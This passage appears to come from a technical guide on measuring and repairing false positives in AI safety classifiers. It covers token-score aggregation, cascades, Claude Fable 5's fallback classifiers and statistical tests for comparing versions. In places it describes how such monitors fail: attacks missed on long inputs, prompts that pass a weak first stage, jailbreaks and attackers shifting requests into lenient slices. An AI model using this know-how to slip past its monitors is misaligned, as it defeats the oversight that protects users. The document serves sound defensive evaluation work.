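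In practice, the checks within a session are correlated, since a session tends to stay on one subject. Suppose 2% of harmless sessions are about computer security and have an FPR of 5% per check, while the classifier never flags the others. The average FPR per check is still 0.1%, but the classifier now interrupts only 1.8% of all harmless sessions, including 92% of those about security. If all the checks in a session always agreed, the overall share would fall to 0.1%. An investigator should therefore count interrupted sessions directly, for each slice, instead of calculating them from the rate per check.

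Running several classifiers side by side interrupts more harmless sessions. If five independent classifiers, each for a different kind of harm and each with an FPR of 0.1%, make a total of 250 checks per session, they interrupt 22% of harmless sessions.

A text guard that rereads the whole conversation at each turn can also add errors, because its verdict may change as harmless turns accumulate. If its FPR starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.01 percentage points with every turn, it interrupts about 16% of harmless 50-turn sessions. A probe on a typical language model is less prone to this because each token's activations depend only on the text up to that point, so later turns don't change the scores of earlier tokens.

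A flagged message that stays in the history can cause further flags. Anthropic's developer guide *Handle streaming refusals* warns that refusals will continue until the developer removes or rephrases the message that triggered the first one, or clears the conversation. Several refusals in one conversation may therefore come from a single mistake.

### Combining the scores of tokens

The same problem arises within a single message when a probe scores every token. Here are the scores for an invented harmless message in which one alarming word causes a spike:

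0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1.

The simplest rule takes the maximum, 0.9. An exponential moving average updates a running score at each token:

EMAₜ = 0.5·sₜ + 0.5·EMAₜ₋₁, starting from EMA₀ = 0,

where sₜ is the score of token t. It reaches 0.49 at the spike and then declines, so the message gets 0.49. A sliding window averages every run of four neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest result, 0.30.

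An attack might produce lower scores over a longer stretch: 0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1.

| Rule | Harmless message | Attack | Flagged at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.70 | Both |
| Peak of the moving average | 0.49 | 0.61 | Attack only |
| Highest window of four tokens | 0.30 | 0.65 | Attack only |
| Mean of all tokens | 0.20 | 0.38 | Neither |

The maximum scores the harmless message above the attack. The combination rule causes this ranking failure, so the investigator can fix it without retraining the probe. The moving average narrowly avoids flagging the harmless message. If the alarming word consisted of two tokens that each scored 0.8, the moving average would peak at 0.62 and flag the message, while the highest window would reach only 0.45.

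The mean ranks these two messages correctly, but it depends heavily on message length. If the attacker adds 92 tokens that score 0.1, the attack's mean falls to 0.12, while the other three results stay the same.

Cunningham and colleagues apply smoothing while they train the probe in Constitutional Classifiers++. Their label covers a whole exchange, although an exchange with a harmful ending may begin harmlessly. They therefore weight the training loss at each token by

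wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σ exp(z̄ᵤ),

where z̄ₜ is the raw score averaged over the 16 tokens up to t, and the sum covers all positions u in the exchange. Take an exchange with only two positions, whose averages are −4 and 2. The first gets 0.25% of the weight and the second 99.75%. In a harmful exchange, the probe can then score the harmless beginning low with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting puts nearly all the penalty on the highest score, which is the one that would interrupt the user.

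In tests on recorded jailbreaks, a window of about 16 tokens let the fewest attacks through, and shorter and much longer windows did worse. The deployed system replaces the window with a moving average, which requires storing only one number between tokens. The two rules give different scores, as the table shows, so developers have to set the threshold using the rule they deploy.

### What long inputs did to the Gemini probes

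A longer text gives even smoothed scores more chances to cross a threshold. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured this with harmless coding requests embedded in code averaging more than 900,000 tokens. They had trained most of the probes only on short inputs and chosen every threshold without using long ones.

| Combination rule | FPR, short prompts | FPR, long prompts | Long attacks missed |
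|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, linear probe | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Peak of the moving average, linear probe | 1.01% | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| Average with learned weights | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Maximum | 0.3% | 7.8% | 0.4% |
| Highest window of ten tokens, with learned weights | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% |

The two linear probes were trained the same way, and whether long inputs cause missed attacks or false positives depends on whether scores are combined using the mean or the moving average. A version that used the maximum with 20 parallel scoring units did far worse than the one in the table, flagging 82.1% of long harmless prompts.

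With an FPR of 1.01% per short prompt, about 14 independent short prompts would have a 13.6% chance of at least one false positive, which equals the moving average's FPR on long prompts. The long prompts are probably far more than 14 times as long as the short ones, so their tokens behave like far fewer independent checks than their length would suggest.

Some of these errors may come from the threshold. If token scores were independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the expected maximum would be about 2.5 for 100 tokens and 4.9 for a million. A threshold that suits short prompts would then be too low for long ones, and a separate threshold for each range of lengths could help. The maximum missed so few long attacks that the threshold for long prompts might be raised, but Kramár and colleagues don't report testing a higher one.

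The window's result is promising, but its 1.2% rate comes from only 10 of 812 prompts, with a 95% interval of about 0.7% to 2.3%. Training on long inputs also worked, giving the probe with learned weights an FPR of 1.17% and a miss rate of 1.34%, but it required 22 times the training resources.

The combination rule matters in conversations too. On harmless multi-turn discussions of security, the linear probe flagged 8.2% of conversations when its scores were combined with a mean and 75.4% when they were combined with a moving average. The published rates suggest that this set had only 61 conversations, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

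### Cascades

A cascade is a two-stage system like Anthropic's, in which a stronger classifier decides the cases that a cheap one finds suspicious. If the first stage flags 5% of harmless messages and the second flags 2% of the harmless ones it receives, the overall FPR is

0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1%.

The TPRs multiply as well. If the first stage catches 95% of violations and the second confirms 90% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%.

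The second stage's error rates must be measured on the messages the first stage passes to it, which are harder to classify than ordinary traffic. Suppose the first stage has a false positive rate (FPR) of 5%, and the second, run alone on all traffic, has an FPR of 0.1%. If the first stage flags every benign message that the second wrongly flags, the cascade's FPR is still 0.1%, and the only gain is less computation. If the two stages' errors are independent, the FPR falls to 0.005%.

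Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes each stage of a real cascade, which decides whether Claude Code, a coding agent, may carry out an action without asking the user. The first stage is instructed to err towards blocking and answers yes or no at once. The second gets the same input but reasons before it answers.

| | First stage | Whole cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
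| Unauthorised actions missed, of 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data theft missed, of 1,000 synthetic attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage therefore blocks about 5% of the harmless actions it receives and confirms about 89% of the real unauthorised ones. The fall in false positives is well established, but the 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases and has a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action, an error that escalating more actions from the first stage wouldn't correct.

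The first stage of a cascade can also flag some cases outright. In Kramár and colleagues' cascade, a probe passes inputs that score below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. If 0.05% of harmless messages score above the upper threshold, the FPR is at least 0.05%, however good the language model is. When the probe sent about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower weighted error than either classifier alone, although the error bars were wide.

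### Anthropic's activation-based first stage

A first stage runs on all traffic, so the compute it uses matters most. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested whether a first stage could reuse activations that the protected model already computes. They trained probes and separate classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. They compared the two using the area under the ROC curve only for FPRs between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale, which gives low FPRs more weight than an ordinary AUROC does.

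A linear probe on the mean activation did worse than the smallest separate classifier. A probe trained the same way but using a moving average of token scores performed about as well as a classifier that needs 2% of the protected model's compute. Retraining only the model's last layer worked about as well as a classifier that needs 25% of that compute.

They calculated the cost of a cascade as

total cost = cost of stage 1 + f × cost of stage 2,

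where f is the share of harmless traffic that reaches the second stage. As first stages, both the moving-average probe and the retrained layer cut the cost more than tenfold without a significant loss in performance.

Some cascades did slightly better than the strongest classifier alone. The researchers attribute this to uncorrelated errors. For example, if the first stage screens out half of the second stage's false positives and only 1% of its correct flags, the FPR halves and the TPR hardly changes. An attacker might make a cascade do worse than the strongest classifier alone, because a prompt that fools the weak first stage never reaches the strong one. The study doesn't measure that risk, because nobody had attacked these classifiers directly.

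### Refusals and compute in Constitutional Classifiers++

The 2026 system builds on this work, and the compute formula explains much of its saving. An earlier cascade in the same paper had a first stage that used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic, so its total was about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the second stage on all traffic. A probe uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5%, which gives 0.055, about an eighth as much. This agrees with the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

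| System | Production traffic refused | Compute, older system = 100 | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 100 | 0.0187 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.038% | 150 | 0.0089 |
| Cascade of two language models | 0.036% | 27.8 | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then probe and language model together | 0.050% | 3.5 | 0.0051 |

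The older system ran two classifiers in parallel and refused about twice as often as the single-classifier system. That is consistent with the increase expected from running classifiers in parallel, but the two systems guarded different models at different times, so their traffic also differed.

The final system refused more often than the earlier cascade, so its clearest advantage is that it uses less compute. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in refusals from the 0.38% rate published for the first Constitutional Classifiers. Compared with the rebuilt older system in the table, the drop is about 32%. The rates include refusals of real violations, so they are upper limits on the share of queries refused by mistake.

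The security figures are less certain than they look. The final system's rate is based on one serious weakness found in about 198,000 attack queries, and its 95% interval includes the rates of all the other systems.

For escalated cases, the final system's weighted average uses raw scores on the open-ended scale:

z = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier.

If the probe scores a message 4 and the second classifier scores it −3, the combined score is 0.85. With a threshold of 0, the system would flag the message even though the second classifier alone would pass it. This could matter for scientists, because the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. But the two kinds of classifier make less similar errors than two language models do, and combining them blocked more attacks in tests at the same refusal rate on ordinary conversations. An investigator should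 log both scores, since the combined score doesn't show which classifier caused the flag.

### The cost of an error after the flag

Once the threshold is fixed, the action that follows a flag doesn't change the FPR, but it does change the consequences of each error. If a reviewer spends three minutes on each of 1,000 false positives, the company loses 50 hours of work. If the system refuses those messages instead, the errors affect users rather than staff.

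A fallback to another model usually disrupts users less than a refusal. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers that another Claude model can usually answer a request that a classifier has blocked. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar arrangement, in which suspicious requests to GPT-5.3-Codex went to the older GPT-5.2. A security professional still gets an answer, but it may be worse. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* acknowledges that legitimate security work may be affected while the company calibrates its classifiers.

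Billing can also depend on the false-positive rate. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a request in most categories is free if it is blocked before any output. Anthropic charges for blocked requests in biology, frontier language-model development, and distillation (using a model's answers to train another model), which it says had the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026.

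Users can report an error only if they notice it. The software developer Simon Willison described how Anthropic had planned to make Claude Fable 5 less effective, without telling users, on requests that its safeguards linked to frontier language-model development. After protests in June 2026, the company replaced this with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. The classifier may have made just as many errors after the change, but users could now see when a request had been flagged and report mistakes.

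When a company penalises accounts for repeated flags, false positives add up over weeks or months. A user whose harmless requests are checked 1,000 times in a month can expect one false positive at an FPR of 0.1%. If the company suspends accounts after three flags, it would suspend about 8% of such users, assuming independent errors. A security researcher with the same number of checks but an FPR of 1% would have a 99.7% chance of suspension. OpenAI restricted whole accounts for GPT-5.3-Codex, let users regain access through a vetting programme, and said it planned to move on from account-level checks.

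When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. The system asks the user only after three consecutive blocks or 20 in total. With a false positive rate of 0.4% per action, 55% of harmless sessions with 200 actions would have at least one block, but only about 1 in 80,000 would have three in a row if errors were independent. Three in a row are probably more common than that, because retries of the same task are likely to trigger the same error.

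Operators can justify more flags when false positives do less harm. In the earlier example, a missed violation did 22 times as much harm as a false positive, and the best score threshold was 2. If a fallback cuts the harm of a false positive to a tenth and protects against violations as well as a refusal does, the best threshold falls to about 1.2. The FPR then rises from 2.3% to 10.9%, and the TPR from 84.1% to 96.1%. An operator who sees more flags after introducing a fallback should therefore check whether someone also lowered the threshold.

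### Replaying wrongly flagged sessions

After an interruption, the investigator should first confirm that a classifier made the decision. Anthropic's interface distinguishes classifier refusals from input-validation errors and from refusals the model writes itself. Classifier refusals arrive as successful responses with a policy category, so a monitor that counts only technical errors will miss them. To find out which rule caused the interruption, she then needs a log of the token scores, the combined score, the score from each later stage, the thresholds and software versions, and the action taken.

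She then reruns the decision with the original rules. If the result differs from the logged one, the deployed system probably has a configuration fault or a different version of the classifier. If it matches, she changes one rule at a time. In this invented example, she replays 1,000 wrongly blocked sessions and 500 violations that the system caught.

| Single change | Harmless sessions released | Violations now missed |
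|---|---|---|
| Window average instead of maximum over tokens | 540 | 12 |
| Newest turn only instead of the whole history | 210 | 95 |
| Second-stage score alone instead of the weighted average | 60 | 10 |
| Threshold of 0.6 instead of 0.5 | 300 | 110 |

The maximum is the main problem here, because replacing it releases more than half of the harmless sessions and misses only 2.4% of the violations. Reading only the newest turn is a poor repair, since it misses attacks spread over several turns. The numbers of released sessions can't be added across rows, because two changes may release the same session. Sessions that stay blocked under every change suggest a problem with the scores themselves, and the investigator should test the readout and the representation for those sessions.

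The replay should also include harmless sessions that the system passed, because a new rule can flag some of them. If the change sends more cases to the second-stage classifier, the replay has to run that classifier on the added cases, because the log has no second-stage scores for them.

A session released under the new rules may be blocked again at a later check, but the log can't show this because it ends at the original block. In the security group, where the FPR is 5% per check, a session released at check 10 has 40 more checks to pass. If the checks are independent, the probability of at least one more false positive is 87%. The investigator can count a session as repaired only if the new rules would let the user finish it.

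## Choosing a repair and checking what it costs

The right repair depends on which test found the fault. Each repair also lets a different kind of violation through.

| Test result | Repair | Violations it may miss | Labelled data it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers find that the policy covers the flagged requests | Rewrite the policy, relabel and retrain | Harmful requests that the new wording permits | Examples on both sides of every changed rule | Old labels stay in the training set, or the new rule depends on facts that the classifier can't see |
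| Scores separate the two classes, but the FPR is over budget everywhere | Reset the threshold for all traffic | Those that score between the old and new thresholds | Thousands of confirmed harmless messages from recent traffic, and violations to measure the loss | The calibration messages don't resemble later traffic |
| Scores separate the classes, but one slice scores too high | Set a separate threshold for the slice | Those in the slice that score between the two thresholds | Harmless messages and violations from the slice | Attackers move their requests into the slice |
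| A new readout on the same vectors separates the classes | Refit the readout | Attack types missing from the new training data | Hundreds of cases of each class, and a second source for testing | The readout learns to recognise the source |
| Edited requests expose a cue that predicted the training labels | Add hard benign cases and retrain | Attacks that resemble the added cases | Varied harmless cases with the cue, and violations with and without it | The classifier learns the style of the added cases |
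| Every readout fails | Change the representation: another layer, a larger model or new fine-tuning | Any type, so all of them need a new test | A full training set and a full test set | Errors appear in traffic that used to pass |
| A replay traces the interruptions to the way the system combines scores or acts on them | Change the output policy | Attacks that only the old rule caught | Recorded sessions of both kinds, with all their scores | The new rule suits short inputs and fails on long ones |

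If more than one repair is possible, the investigator should compare them on the same slice at the same FPR. In Case B, the refitted readout caught about four times as many violations as a higher threshold, which missed five in six. That makes the higher threshold a poor alternative, even though refitting needs new labels.

A repair may reduce false positives and still miss more violations than before. It lowers the total cost of errors if

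(false positives removed) · c_FP > (extra violations missed) · c_FN.

If a missed violation is 22 times as bad as a false positive, a repair is worthwhile only if it removes more than 22 false positives for each extra violation missed.

Developers should set the threshold after making any other repairs, because retraining changes the scores and a new combination rule changes what the threshold applies to. A company that needs to reduce false positives quickly can raise the threshold while it retrains, but the temporary value will probably be wrong for the new classifier.

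### Claude Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use, but adds classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When a classifier fires in the company's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic said at launch that it had tuned these safeguards conservatively and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8. In the model's system card, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had put robustness and coverage first to launch sooner, and would improve precision later.

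Users soon reported false positives. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the fallback the day after launch, though Fable answered it normally by the time the article appeared. According to ilsoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*, the immunologist Derya Unutmaz triggered the safeguards by using standard oncology terms. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that routine incident response, detection and basic forensic work triggered the fallback in his first tests.

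The 5% is a share of sessions averaged over all users, and it includes correct flags. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief UK took it to be a false-positive rate and saw far more false flags than that. If 3% of sessions concerned biology and 95% of those fell back, biologists could hardly use the model, but biology would add less than 3 percentage points to the average.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous, undated test, measured flag rates by subject. It sent Fable 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a public collection of exam questions.

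| Subject | Blocked, of 15 questions |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 in each |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, and Anthropic had reported that the model underlying Fable very rarely refused benign prompts in its general safety tests, so the blocks very probably came from the new classifiers. Fable blocked high-school biology questions more often than virology questions, which the test report emphasises, but with so few questions, a gap this large would appear about one time in ten even if the true rates were equal. There is firmer evidence that the classifier blocks some elementary questions, including one about natural selection in giraffes.

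In the command-line program used for this test, a flag produced an error instead of an answer from Opus, and one error could halt a multi-agent session. Constantin (2026), in *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, also mentions sessions that stopped mid-task. Users lost less when the fallback worked. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark for AI agents, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable completed itself and 17.6% on tasks that its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. Some of this gap may exist because the diverted tasks were harder.

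The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defends the launch by arguing that the real alternative to falling back in 5% of cases was using Opus for everything. That is a reasonable argument for releasing Fable with broad classifiers, but it doesn't help anyone choose between repairs now that the model is available.

A change to the output policy can affect the classifier, as happened with the safeguard on frontier language-model development. Anthropic estimated that the original, hidden safeguard would have affected roughly 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026). In a statement quoted by Willison, the company explained that visible safeguards have to be robust because users can probe them, whereas hidden ones can be targeted more narrowly, with very few false positives. By that reasoning, the switch to a visible fallback would require a broader classifier and cause more false flags.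 Replaying old sessions wouldn't reveal this increase, because it depends on how attackers respond to the change.

### The August revision of the biology rules

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a repair that started with the policy. The company rewrote the classifier's constitution with detailed exceptions for benign uses and asked internal and external experts for comments. It then produced new training data from the new rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research content. (Dual-use work can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes.)

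In the company's testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Fable can now answer far more questions about lab results, symptoms and basic biology. It still sends questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, the newer fallback model for biology.

This history suggests that the policy caused most of the original flags. Anthropic says it deliberately launched Fable with almost all biology queries blocked. Many of the resulting flags, which the company calls false positives, were correct applications of a very broad rule. The exam test fits this explanation, because a classifier trained to catch nearly all biology would block natural selection along with virology.

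Imperfect ranking probably also contributed. A company whose classifier could reliably tell a pupil's question from a weapons researcher's would have little reason to block both. Anthropic says the revised classifier is better at distinguishing benign from dual-use queries, which would mean retraining improved the ranking.

Outsiders can't confirm either explanation, because they don't have the scores or the thresholds. Suppose the classifier flagged 60% of harmless biology questions before the revision and 9% afterwards, a fall of 85%. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, at least three different changes could produce these rates, depending on the sensitivity d′.

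| Possible change | TPR before | TPR after |
|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold, d′ = 3 | 99.9% | 95.1% |
| Higher threshold, d′ = 1 | 89.5% | 36.7% |
| Retraining raises d′ from 1 to 3, with a new threshold | 89.5% | 95.1% |

An outside tester could repeat the exam questions and confirm that Fable blocks fewer of them, but the result would be the same in all three rows. To tell the rows apart, the tester would need the scores or a large set of real violations. Anthropic's announcement gives no figure for missed violations before or after the change. By contrast, Kramár and colleagues reported both false positives and missed attacks in their tests of the Gemini probes, so readers can compare the two for each design.

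Anthropic has also described the 85% in two ways. In August, Anthropic said it was the fall in all biology-related fallbacks. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described it as the fall in flags on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. These descriptions can both be accurate if such requests caused nearly all the original fallbacks. If they had caused 70% and the other fallbacks had stayed the same, the total would have fallen by only about 60%.

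### Changes to the cybersecurity classifier

Anthropic made the cybersecurity classifier stricter before making it more permissive. In June, after researchers at Amazon reported a way around it, Anthropic trained a version that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), this version also flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had already given Fable a larger "safety margin" than any earlier model, knowingly blocking more requests that were probably harmless in order to miss fewer harmful ones.

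Anthropic later published four categories of cybersecurity request, which help to decide whether a given block is an error.

| Category | Examples | Status of a block |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development | Correct |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development | Correct under the policy, even if the user is a professional |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can find | Often part of the deliberate margin |
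| Benign use | Debugging, patching, incident response, questions about historical vulnerabilities | Probably a false positive |

The administrator's question about the Apache Struts exploit belongs in the last category, since she asks about a historical vulnerability and a patch. The incident-response work that Lee described belongs there too. Some users also complained about blocked penetration tests, but the classifier correctly flagged those under this policy. The complaints therefore include both classifier errors and objections to the rules.

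Claude Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Anthropic told Claude Code users to expect around 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, partly because Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, though still not to write exploits for them. Elsewhere in the same post, the company describes the change as 60% fewer false positives.

If the policy has changed, the drop in interventions can exceed the number of errors corrected. Suppose interventions fell from 100 to 40, and 25 of the 60 that disappeared were for vulnerability searches that the old policy was meant to block. Those 25 flags were correct at the time, so at most 35 of the 60 were corrected errors. An evaluation of such a repair should label the test cases under both policies and report the effect of the policy change separately from the reduction in errors.

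Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 gives better evidence than the August biology announcement because it covers both kinds of error. The classifiers reached the ceiling of a test of harmful examples. To test harmless cases, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity-related sessions from two older models and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5 did, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Some of the remaining gap is deliberate. Anthropic kept a wider margin for Fable 5.1 because it is more capable.

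A perfect test score can't rule out a small loss in detection, though. If the test had 300 harmful examples and the classifier flagged them all, the true miss rate could still be 1%. The language model that selected the defensive sessions may also have made mistakes. In a separate test on searches for vulnerabilities, Anthropic drew the cases from traffic found by its monitoring probes, so the test probably left out requests that those probes don't detect.

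### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic had faced a similar problem with its first Constitutional Classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions. Attackers spent an estimated 3,000-plus hours on the prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets detailed answers to most forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much compute for practical deployment.

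The developers generated training data from written rules that described harmless categories as well as harmful ones, so they could move the boundary by editing the rules and generating new examples. The improved version refused 0.38 percentage points more production traffic than the unguarded model, or 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000. It added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. In a test, 86% of synthetic jailbreaks succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them.

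The improved version shows that a classifier can refuse little ordinary traffic and still stop most of the attacks in such a test. These figures compare whole systems, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the training data and how much from the threshold. They also don't measure how much the repair weakened security, because human attackers tested the prototype, while the improved version's 4.4% comes from synthetic attacks. To measure that, the developers would have to run both versions on the same attacks.

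### Comparing two versions on the same cases

Suppose that an old and a new version both score 1,000 confirmed violations.

| | New version flags | New version passes |
|---|---|---|
| Old version flags | 870 | 30 |
| Old version passes | 10 | 90 |

The old version has a TPR of 90% and the new one 88%. If these rates came from separate samples of 1,000 violations, two equally good versions would differ by at least this much about 15% of the time. But both versions scored the same 1,000 violations and agreed on 960, so only the 40 they disagreed on, called discordant cases, provide evidence about the difference.

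McNemar's test uses just these cases. Let b be the number that only the old version flags and c the number that only the new version flags. If the versions are equally good, each discordant case is as likely to fall in one group as in the other. The test statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (30 − 10)² / 40 = 10.

Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven only about 0.2% of the time, so the new version very probably misses more violations. If the discordant cases had split 110 to 90, the difference in TPR would still be 2 points, but χ² would be 2 and the evidence would be weak. With fewer than about 25 discordant cases, an exact binomial test is safer than this approximation.

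A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that the repair is free. The 95% interval for the loss in TPR is approximately

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 · √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n,

where n is the number of violations. In the example, this gives a loss of 0.8 to 3.2 percentage points. With only 100 violations and discordant counts of 3 and 1, the interval would run from a gain of 2 points to a loss of 6. The developers should therefore decide in advance how large a loss they can accept, and collect enough violations to rule out a larger one. If the versions disagree on 4% of violations, estimating the difference to within 1 percentage point takes about 1,500 violations.

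The same test works for harmless cases. It also highlights the ones that only the new version flags, which may come from users who had no reason to complain before.

### Comparing the versions at an equal false-positive rate

The new version may miss more violations only because its threshold is higher. Suppose the old version in the example has an FPR of 1% and the new one has an FPR of 0.4%. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the four combinations are as follows.

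| | TPR at an FPR of 1% | TPR at an FPR of 0.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 90% | 83% |
| New version | 93% | 88% |

The new version ranks cases better, since it catches more violations at either FPR. Raising the old version's threshold to reach the same FPR would have lowered TPR by 7 percentage points instead of 2. If both versions had the same TPR at an equal FPR, the developers could have gotten the same result by changing the old version's threshold.

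The developers should set both thresholds on a separate calibration set, because setting them on the test cases would make the FPRs look closer to equal than they are. They should also repeat the comparison for each important slice and type of attack. Performance can improve overall but get worse on one of them, as happened when Tehabsim and colleagues changed MTK's reference prompts.

As in the readout test, cases drawn only from complaints favour the new version. If both versions have the same FPR but share only 60% of their false positives, the new version passes the other 40% of the old version's false positives and flags an equal number of other harmless messages, which the complaints don't include. Violations drawn only from the old version's flags bias the test against the new version, because it may miss some of them but gets no credit for catching violations the old version missed.

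### Running the new version in parallel

Recorded test cases may no longer represent current traffic. Developers can check this by running the new version on live messages while the old one still makes all the decisions, as Cunningham and colleagues did for a month with Constitutional Classifiers++.

In the service with 1,000,000 messages a month, the old version flags 2,000 messages, including about 400 violations. The new version flags 900, of which the old version also flags 750. Reviewers need to label only the 1,400 messages that only one version flags, because the others can't affect the difference between the versions.

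| | Messages | Violations | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the old version flags | 1,250 | 25 | 1,225 |
| Only the new version flags | 150 | 15 | 135 |

The new version produces 1,090 fewer false positives and catches 10 fewer violations. If this traffic contains 560 violations, as estimated earlier, the TPR falls from about 71% to about 70%. The new version removes 109 false positives for each extra missed violation, so it is worth using if a missed violation is 22 times as bad as a false flag, but not if it is 1,000 times as bad.

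The repair misses an estimated 10 more violations, with a 95% interval from about 2 fewer to about 22 more. If one missed violation counts as much as 22 false positives, the decision is the same anywhere in this range, because even at the upper end the repair removes about 50 false positives for each additional violation it misses.

A parallel run also has limits. When the old version blocks a session, the new version can't score the messages that would have followed. A classifier that reads answers can't judge an answer that the old version prevented or cut short. Attackers also respond only to the version that blocks them, so they may find a weakness in the new one within days of its release. The developers therefore need people to attack it before then. Rare kinds of attack may not occur in a month of traffic, so the developers have to test for those with recorded or newly written examples.

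After these checks, developers can use the new version for a small, randomly chosen share of users and compare their completed sessions and reported errors with those of other users. Running the old version in the background for a few more weeks would show which messages the new version passes that the old one would have flagged.

### A final test set that no one tuned on

If developers test many variants and pick the best scorer, its score will be high partly by chance. With 1,000 violations and a true TPR of 90%, the standard error of the measured TPR is 0.95 percentage points. If 20 variants all had this true TPR and independent errors, the best would score about 91.8% on average. Variants tested on the same cases make similar errors, so the overestimate is usually smaller, but it can still hide a drop in TPR of a point or two.

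The developers therefore need a final test set that they don't use to train, choose a layer or set a threshold. It should include a random sample of recent harmless traffic, hard benign cases and every important kind of violation. Reviewers should label these examples without knowing which version flagged them.

As in the readout test, no user or template should contribute to both the training data and the final set. Similar wording across the two can still weaken the test, as it may have done for Li and Liu's trigger-word sentences. Cases written by other people, or collected after training ended, would make the test stricter.

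The developers should write down what counts as success before they open the final set. They might require an FPR below 0.5% on the slice that caused the complaints, and a 95% interval that rules out a TPR loss of more than 2 percentage points. If the new version fails and they use the errors to improve it, the set becomes development data and they need a new final set for the next version.
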